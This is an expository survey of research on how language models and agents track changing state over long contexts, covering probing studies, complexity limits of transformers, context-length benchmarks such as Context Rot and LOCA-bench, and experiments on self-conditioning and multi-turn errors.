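*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on the activations at that final "the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the whole layout placed fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers also found no sign that the model works through the changes in order from layer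 to layer. They concluded that it gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the unfinished sentence.

A probe at a single word could miss a picture spread over many words, but an intervention study supports the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used a text that placed a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, swapped the contents of R and S, and asked what R contained. If the model updated its picture at the swap, the activations at the end of that sentence should hold the new contents of all three boxes. Changing those activations affected mainly the answer about one box. Changing the activations just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question named. The model seems to have kept "Box S contains the sock" as written and used the swap to redirect a question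 about R to S. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of 38. The results held with more boxes and with a second swap that was irrelevant to the question, but a long series could include several relevant swaps.

This resembles a possibility Levine and Klin raised about human readers, that they may work out a character's location only when a later sentence requires it. Tang and colleagues found that it can also fail when a text removes an object from a box, because the model marks the object as removed without reliably tying the mark to that box. They predicted that if two boxes each held a pill and the text removed one, the model would tend to leave out the other as well. CodeLlama-13B left out the remaining pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 27% of the time. When the researchers erased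 the mark, the model included the omitted pill in almost three-quarters of these cases.

A coding agent might make a similar mistake if it deleted a settings file from one folder and then treated a file of the same name elsewhere as gone. When an object in the text was taken out of one box and then put into another, CodeLlama-13B failed to track it 62% of the time, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B failed only 1% of the time. Current frontier models may make few such mistakes, but outside researchers cannot examine the activations of closed models such as Claude and GPT-6.

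### When a model does keep a running state

Models can maintain something much like the belief state that Kaelbling and colleagues defined. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters, each generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between a few hidden states and emits a letter at each move. The best prediction of the next letter depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the letters so far.

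The models had to infer both the process and its current state from the string itself. Late in strings of 20,000 letters, probes recovered the correct probabilities from the activations at the best layer with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match. Replacing it with a random belief did not have this effect. The models therefore represented the belief state, or something closely related to it, and this representation influenced their predictions.

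This result shows less about long-term memory than the length of the strings suggests. The model had thousands of letters from which to learn the process, but its current belief may depend mostly on the last few. For a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as accurately as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Its activations held somewhat more information than its predictions used, but the experiment did not test whether a model remembers one important change from thousands of steps back.

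The results of the letter and box experiments may differ because of what the model has to predict. In the letter task, every prediction depends on the current belief, whereas in the box task no prediction depends on the full layout until the question arrives. Models may therefore maintain a state when they need it to predict the next token, and otherwise work it out later. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would help explain why an agent might use the new port number in its next request and leave the old one in its log-in test.

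### What one pass can and cannot compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces a token, however long the text is. Theorists compare transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve, using gates that can count their inputs. In the class NC¹, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does when a model combines neighbouring swaps. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but this is unproven, so the results below have to assume it.

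*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes following five objects through repeated rearrangements as NC¹-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the complexity class NC¹. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the hardest state-tracking problems, including this one, at every length if NC¹ differs from TC⁰, the class that bounds what such transformers can compute. In that case, no fixed-depth transformer could follow five cups through an unlimited number of shuffles in one pass.

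Three cups are easier, because their movements reduce to addition. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. Give each swap a number c, the sum of the two positions it exchanges, subtracting 3 if the sum reaches 3. Left-middle is then 1, middle-right is 0 and left-right is 2. A swap moves the ball from position x to c − x, adding 3 if the result is negative. (This also works for a cup that stays put: if the ball is at position 2 during a left-middle swap, 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.) After the four swaps in the table, the ball is at

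x₄ = x₀ − c₁ + c₂ − c₃ + c₄ = 0 − 1 + 0 − 2 + 1 = −2,

and adding 3 gives position 1, the middle. A model can add these terms in parallel, so a longer game doesn't require more layers. Li and colleagues give the general form of this argument for three objects. Five objects allow no such shortcut unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same.

A transformer can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the latest order, and each new token gives it another pass through all its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can solve the five-object problem this way. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on how much it writes can carry out any computation that a computer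 can. But *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A model that writes out every step can also copy one wrongly and carry the mistake forward.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests how well current models track state in practice. Its benchmark, StateBench, sorts changes into four levels of difficulty: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it by reference to itself (x = x + 5), and swapping it with another variable. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well when variables were set once or overwritten, but their accuracy on self-referential changes and swaps fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. At those lengths, writing out each change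 would take hundreds or thousands of steps without an error.

When a server moves from port 8080 to 8081, the new value overwrites the old one. Frontier models handle overwrites well in isolation, so the formal limit doesn't explain why an agent might keep using 8080. That limit is more relevant when an agent renames files in a chain, keeps a running count or traces a program by hand. StateBench's developers also examined real Python functions and found that in many of them, as in the harder StateBench problems, altering a variable at almost any step could change the final result.

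Training matters as well as architecture. Olmo-3-Hybrid combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token. In theory, these layers can track swaps among a fixed set of variables in sequences of any length, but the model scored at chance on swaps even in short sequences. Wording also made a large difference. Small models were almost perfect on some of the easiest problems when the text described changes to "magic numbers", but close to chance when it described the same changes to spreadsheet cells. A situation model in the psychologists' sense should depend much less on phrasing.

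### From one pass to a long episode

An agent's episode consists of many forward passes, with text written between them. When the harness compacts the transcript into a summary, the model can no longer use the activations for the removed text. However well it represented the situation before, it has to rebuild its picture from the summary.

These experiments show that models can represent a state and use it in short, controlled tasks, but not that the representation would last through a thousand-step episode. The box texts are a few sentences long, and Li and colleagues trained on sequences of 100 steps. None of the experiments includes compaction, tool use or a world that the model's own actions alter. Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the representation would last. As a text listed more operations, their probes became less accurate at reading, from the box's number, which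 object had left which box, though the cruder mark on the object itself stayed easy to read. Over a longer text, the model may still register that an object has gone after losing track of where it had been, unless the agent has written that down.

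## Experiments that vary the length of the context

Late in an episode, an agent's context holds more text, its surroundings have changed more often, and more of its own mistakes may be on record. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers give a model the same task several times, adding more material around it each time, and measure how often the model succeeds. If the task stays the same, any loss of accuracy must come from the added material. But the loss may not be due to length alone, because the content of the material can also matter, and the task itself can become harder as material is added.

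### From planted sentences to *Context Rot*

In the simplest version, called "needle in a haystack", the tester plants one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. The tester can control exactly where the evidence is, but *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find. The question also usually repeats the sentence's words, and models soon scored almost perfectly on the test.

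"Lost in the Middle", by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in recent models. But a later study that tried 11 positions found no notable difference between them.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the wording shared by the question and the relevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Small models do poorly at any length and worse as the text grows. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Most of the questions also require outside knowledge, such as which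 city the opera house is in, so NoLiMa tests that knowledge as well as the ability to find relevant text without matching words.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) extended this work to 18 models, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. One question asked for the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, with the answer hidden among essays or research papers. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the answer's wording was less like the question's. Adding one similar but wrong answer, such as advice from a professor, reduced accuracy further, and adding four reduced it more. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer in these cases, whereas Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and Chroma could not explain why.

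Chroma also tested models with questions about chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. The models answered much better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4 received a full history, it replied that the history did not include the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting some tomatoes, although both dates were there.

In another test, models had to copy a sequence of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single word altered. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. But the model's own output lengthens the context in this test, so early copying errors may have caused later ones. Separate experiments are needed to study this effect, called self-conditioning.

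### When a model can recite the evidence but not use it

A model may fail on a long text because it doesn't find the relevant passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other tasks were school mathematics, short programs and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The evidence stayed in one block at the start, where models find it most easily. In separate runs, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure.

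With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited the MMLU material perfectly 97% of the time at 30,000 tokens, the same as with no filler, but its accuracy on the questions fell from 63% to 39%. In the addition task, perfect recitations fell from 100% to 83%, while correct answers fell from 96% to 11%.

The researchers then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and in another version they put the spaces before the evidence so that the question came directly after the evidence. Finally, they hid the filler from the model's attention but left the position numbers unchanged. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, with a gap of 30,000 positions between them.

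| Filler given to Llama 3.1 8B (30,000 tokens) | Correct sums (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96–97 | 63 |
| Essays between evidence and question | 11 | 39 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48 | 43 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 77 | 44 |
| Hidden filler between evidence and question | 47 | 42 |

Mistral 7B also lost accuracy in all these conditions. With a context of about 26,000 tokens, its score on school mathematics rose from 36% to 67% when it first recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. The model could evidently retrieve the evidence and use it, but the long context made it worse at solving the problems.

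Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly but lost 7 points on school mathematics, where Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The Claude model fell from 82% to about 15% on MMLU. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and all five models are now old.

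### Whether any filler is neutral

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hidden filler and blank spaces are poor ways to test the effect of length. The models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length. When Liu hid the same filler but kept the position numbers, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell to about half. Hiding the filler creates a gap that the model never encounters in training, so the drop in accuracy may not reflect the effect of ordinary length.

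Blank spaces had a similar problem. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same number of tokens of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. This weakens two of Du and colleagues' main controls. It doesn't explain their result with essays, which are visible prose. With 7,500 tokens of essays, Llama lost 21 points on MMLU, while its share of perfect recitations fell by less than 2 points. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The two studies are compatible if unrelated text does little harm to finding a fact but more to reasoning with it, at least in small models.

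Liu also replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same form, such as codes for other nouns, and some of these statements gave the river a different code. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy then fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the two kinds of statement, codes for other nouns lowered accuracy only slightly, and almost all the loss came from conflicting codes for the river.

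However, nothing in these texts shows which of the river's codes is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess between two codes, which would halve the probability of the correct answer. At 2,048 tokens, adding one conflicting code cut the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to the correct one to about a quarter of its original value, so only part of the loss reflects a weakness in the model. Poikarayil and colleagues told their models which statement to trust, and obsolete statements still hurt the models' performance.

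### LOCA-bench: the same request in a larger world

Agents collect most of the text in their context by acting, and anything they fail to look up never enters it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) therefore enlarges the environment while keeping the instructions the same. In one task, an agent has to use a course website and emails to list a student's final exams in a spreadsheet. A generator can add courses, announcements and irrelevant messages, as well as exceptions such as courses without an exam.

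The benchmark has 15 tasks of this kind, adapted from Toolathlon, an earlier agent benchmark. To measure an environment's size, the researchers ran scripts that collected all the tool output an agent would need to read and counted its tokens. They used seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of each task at each size, for a total of 525 trials per model. Local copies of services such as email, calendars and databases gave the same responses as the real ones. A trial counted as a success only if the final state of the environment was correct.

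All seven models ran in a plain loop, without summaries or a memory store. These are their success rates at five of the seven sizes:

| Model (context window) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (130K) | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
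| MiniMax-M2.1 (200K) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 (200K) | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (260K) | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

The largest drops were probably caused by truncation as well as length. When the context exceeded a model's window, the harness cut off the oldest part, which could force the agent to look things up again. This probably affected Claude and most of the open models at 256K. Gemini's window was much larger, but its success rate still fell from 64% to 17%.

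The amount of work also grows with the text. More courses can mean more exams to list, and one wrong entry fails the whole trial. An agent that handled each exam correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a perfect list of ten exams 90% of the time but a perfect list of a hundred only 37% of the time, even though its accuracy per exam was the same. LOCA-bench therefore measures how well agents cope with a larger world, which involves more work as well as a longer context.

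The records of individual runs show several kinds of failure. One agent had to search an online shop for all the products that met certain conditions. It stopped after fetching the first 100 and finding none that qualified, although the shop had more than 200. Another was supposed to keep the column names in an existing file but wrote its results without opening the file. A third read a vibration value of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46.

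The agent in the shop never saw the other products, so it had not forgotten anything. This kind of failure seems to have been common, because most models stopped making more tool calls once the environment reached about 96,000 tokens, no matter how much more there was to read. The wrong vibration value is closer to losing track. The agent had observed the correct number, which had not changed, but its working picture became false anyway.

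### How much of the drop remains in newer models

On one demanding test of finding text, accuracy now barely drops as the context gets longer. In OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains several very similar requests, and the model must give the response to a particular one, such as the third. With eight such requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, released in the second half of 2026. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The older results on planted sentences and near misses therefore do not describe what the best models can now do.

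Tasks with several dependent steps have improved less. In GraphWalks, a model receives a list of links between points and has to trace them. In Anthropic's June 2026 results, reproduced by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million when it had to follow links outward from a starting point. With a million tokens, it scored 97.5 when it only had to find the points that linked directly to a given one. Longer lists also describe larger graphs, so the task itself gets harder as the context grows.

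Agents have also improved, but they still succeed less often as tasks get larger. MiniMax-M3 completed 49.3% of LOCA-bench tasks at 256K in a plain loop, compared with 5.3% for M2.1, though M3 also has a much larger context window. Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Context as an Environment*, tested Qwen3.8-Max with a harness that periodically summarized its history. It succeeded on 86.7% of tasks at 128K and 65.3% at 256K. The same model lost only 4 points between those sizes when it processed tool output with code and kept most of it out of its context. This suggests that the text in the context caused much of the drop, although code is also less likely to skip a page of products. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues found that three models still generally succeeded less often as LOCA-bench environments grew.

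### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is that attention spreads over more and more items. An attention head gives each token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If s* is the score of the evidence and s_j is the score of each other token, the share that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^{s*} / (e^{s*} + Σ_j e^{s_j})

Suppose the evidence is a single token with an attention score of 10, and every unrelated token scores 0. The evidence then has a relative weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and each unrelated token has a weight of 1. Among 1,000 unrelated tokens, the evidence keeps 96% of the attention. Halving its share would take about 22,000 unrelated tokens, or a single near copy that also scores 10. Length alone can therefore dilute attention, but it takes far fewer tokens when they closely resemble the evidence.

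Liu measured this share of attention in 126,473 trials on five small models. It accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, whereas the length of the text accounted for 2% to 8%. But Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, and in texts with no rival code the share explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. The measurements therefore support the view that conflicting statements do harm through attention, but they are weaker evidence about filler that conflicts with nothing. Dilution of attention also can't explain the losses that Du and colleagues found with hidden filler, because hidden tokens receive no attention.

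The evidence that similar distractors do harm is stronger, because experimenters can change the filler's content while keeping its amount fixed. In *UNREAL* (2026), passages that a search selected as relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the gap widened with the number of passages. Unrelated material can be almost harmless, even for models that use tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gave models 128 tool descriptions, most of them from unrelated domains, instead of only the relevant ones. Average accuracy with standard tool calls fell by 2.3 points, though the test had only 31 items per condition.

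A model may also do badly at long range because its training included few long texts. It has to represent how far apart two tokens are, and the largest distances rarely occur in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation for their results, and the damage from hidden filler fits it well. A method called STRING tests the idea more directly by replacing rarely trained distances with more familiar ones while the model is running. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reports that STRING raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa by 1.3 points at 4,000 tokens and by 9.5 points at 32,000, as the explanation predicts. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was no larger at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000. Both models still became less accurate as the text grew, so unfamiliar distances are probably only part of the cause.

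### Longer texts in which nothing changes

Experiments that lengthen the context with essays, blank spaces or random numbers can show that a long context makes a model less reliable at a given step, and they do show this for small models reasoning over ordinary prose. But the added text doesn't describe a situation that the model has to keep up to date. These experiments can't show that an agent sends a request to port 8080 because its context is long, since its transcript also contains competing statements about the port. Even in LOCA-bench, the exams and products change only when the agent edits them.

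The studies of human readers led to the prediction that changes in the situation cause more errors than added text does. Latent List, a 2024 test from Google DeepMind that Chroma describes, comes close to testing this. A model must work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list. The testers then add either print statements, which don't change the list, or operations that cancel each other out, such as adding an item and then removing it. The final list is the same either way, but the cancelling operations lowered performance more.

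This supports the prediction, though the models were older and were reading code instead of acting. StateBench covers recent models but can't separate the effects of length and change, because every line it adds is another change. A version of LOCA-bench could separate them for agents by altering the shop's stock levels while the agent worked and keeping the number of products the same.

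## Experiments that vary the errors in an agent's own history

Even a very accurate agent will probably make a mistake if its task is long enough. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. The agent then completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H, the number of steps it can complete with probability s:

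H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the agent has to complete a task half the time, s is 0.5. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can then handle tasks of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can handle tasks of 693.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue for separate world models, which store an explicit state and a rule for how actions change it. A language model builds each new token on text that may already contain its own errors, so they expect its chance of staying on a valid path for n steps to shrink as p^n, where p is the chance that each step is valid. They argue that a world model can compare its state with feedback and correct it. In their test, a group of agents trained on an explicit simulation of a game called FLUX won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for language models working from text. But these agents had practised the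 game itself, which may explain much of the gap.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. It applies to any system that meets these assumptions, whether the system predicts text or updates a state. If an agent with 99% accuracy corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and H rises from 69 to 693. If accuracy falls as the episode goes on, the formula overestimates H.

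Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a short test, but it extends H from 69 steps to 138. They then tested whether accuracy stays constant, as the formula assumes.

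### A running sum with an edited history

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and reported the running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

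One experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not count against every later turn. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while also looking up numbers.

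A model's accuracy per turn could fall because its context grows or because the context contains errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If the model does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, its own errors can't be the cause, and the length of the history probably is. Self-conditioning is the drop in accuracy at turn 100 when more of the earlier answers are wrong. Length can't cause this drop, because the history is equally long whatever the share of errors.

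The experiment found both effects. The effect of length mostly disappeared in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But self-conditioning remained, and their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of a useful ability. Models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which lets them pick up a new task from a few correct examples but also makes another wrong total likely after a long series of them.

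### Reasoning, self-checks and shorter histories

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether all or none of the earlier answers were wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their reasoning after each turn, so they approached each total afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to work step by step did not have the same benefit.

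Telling models to check their previous total before continuing did not solve the problem either. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, because fewer old errors remained in its context. In this task the model needs only the latest total from its history, much as an agent with a correct belief state doesn't need the rest of its history. But an agent that discarded its older turns might lose the only mention of a server's port or a user's instruction.

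Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers models could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These figures are now dated, and a single reply contains no earlier turns that could cause self-conditioning. Newer models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that runs as a 3D world. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was only about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell least when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex harness. The benchmark does not separate the effect of earlier errors from the greater difficulty of longer sequences.

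A simpler state is easier to maintain. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models in the same range of sizes on a counter that rose by one at each step, and they tracked it accurately where the running sum had failed. When the researchers inserted blocks of extra text, the models lost track of the counter far more often than they failed at the work within a single step.

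### Failed attempts at the same problem

Reasoning doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier error. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. These are some of the results on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each:

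| Model | Correct with no draft (%) | One wrong draft (%) | Two wrong drafts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The strongest models lost little. On two of the other three contests, a single wrong draft barely affected GPT-5. The Qwen3 models, which had ignored wrong totals when they reasoned, did much worse here.

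The two results are compatible if models find a wrong number easier to ignore than a wrong line of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, to test whether models follow the reasoning in a draft. Models' solutions were closer in structure to a failed attempt when they had seen it first. Accuracy on most tasks still dropped when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. The students in the warehouse studies also kept relying on a claim they knew was false. But most of the models read drafts that another model had written, so the experiment shows the effect of errors in the context, whoever made them.

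Repeating an error makes it more harmful, at least in small models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) had a user repeatedly ask the same question without comment, while the assistant's earlier replies all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by at least a further 14% as the wrong replies increased from one to five. Training on conversations with planted errors made models considerably better at recovering.

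### Requests that arrive in pieces

An early answer can also do harm because it rests on an assumption that later turns out to be false. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. The user later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours, and then has to revise this to five.

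In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering six kinds of task, 15 models scored an average of 39% lower when requests arrived in pieces. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so rewording was not the main cause. Context rot is also an unlikely cause, because most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. The models also became less consistent, with the gap between their better and worse attempts at the same request more than doubling.

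In the coding and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the final fifth. The early starters did worse even though they could try again at every later turn and kept their best score. This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early when they had misunderstood the request anyway.

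Another comparison gives stronger evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. After giving the last piece of the request, the simulated user told GPT-4o that its earlier answers were wrong and restated the whole request. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement. When it received the same list of requirements in a new conversation, it scored 90.9. It had the full request in a single message both times, so the earlier conversation seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

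Spreading a task over several turns does not in itself harm performance. Models did not get worse at translating a document when Laban and colleagues gave it to them two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely requires a change to the translation of an earlier one. On tasks where performance did fall, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. They also wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

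Newer models still have this weakness. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) found a severe drop in DeepSeek-V3.2's performance even when it reasoned, and proposes rewriting the scattered messages as one explicit instruction. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured drops ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate the answers it gives when a request is complete can largely close the gap.

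Li and colleagues also tested how much of the drop comes from the models' own replies. They replayed conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points, compared with an average drop of 18.6 points across their five models. Repeating the word to match the length of the original replies made no difference, so the gain did not come from a shorter history.

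The small average effect combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, though some of these results would have changed on any rerun. The removal raised scores by 22 points when the task was to call software functions and lowered scores by 13 points in coding, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. A harness that deletes a model's whole history therefore removes work the model needs along with mistakes that mislead it.

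### Errors that remain in the world

The running sum shows that a model can have the right plan and all the facts and still fail to carry a state forward, and that wrong answers in its history make this failure more likely. But the state is a single number, and every turn changes it in the same way. An agent on a software project has to track many objects in different places, most of which stay the same when one changes. A log-in test, for example, may still use the old port. The agent also has to decide what to look up and remember what the work is for. The running sum also gives the model no feedback, whereas an agent that sends a request to the wrong port gets no reply and has a reason to investigate.

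In the running sum, correcting the transcript removes the error, because the sum exists only in the transcript. But if an agent has written the wrong port into a settings file, correcting the transcript doesn't fix the file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped agents partway through a task, edited either the history or the world, and let another model continue.

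In one experiment, agents filled in a grid such as a weekly plan, using tools to find the right meal or venue for each square. The researchers selected 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the history unedited, the models got 50% of the next few unfinished squares right. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, while adding a note with no useful content gave 51%. The models got only 44% right when the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong value in the grid.

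The models probably did worse partly because they had no reason to return to a square that appeared finished, but more than half of the loss came from other squares. Unlike the rewritten history, the helpful note came from the user, left the wrong value visible and showed that work remained.

The other experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then either kept the change or undid it, and showed the next model a message reporting either success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together completed these shares of the tasks:

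| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

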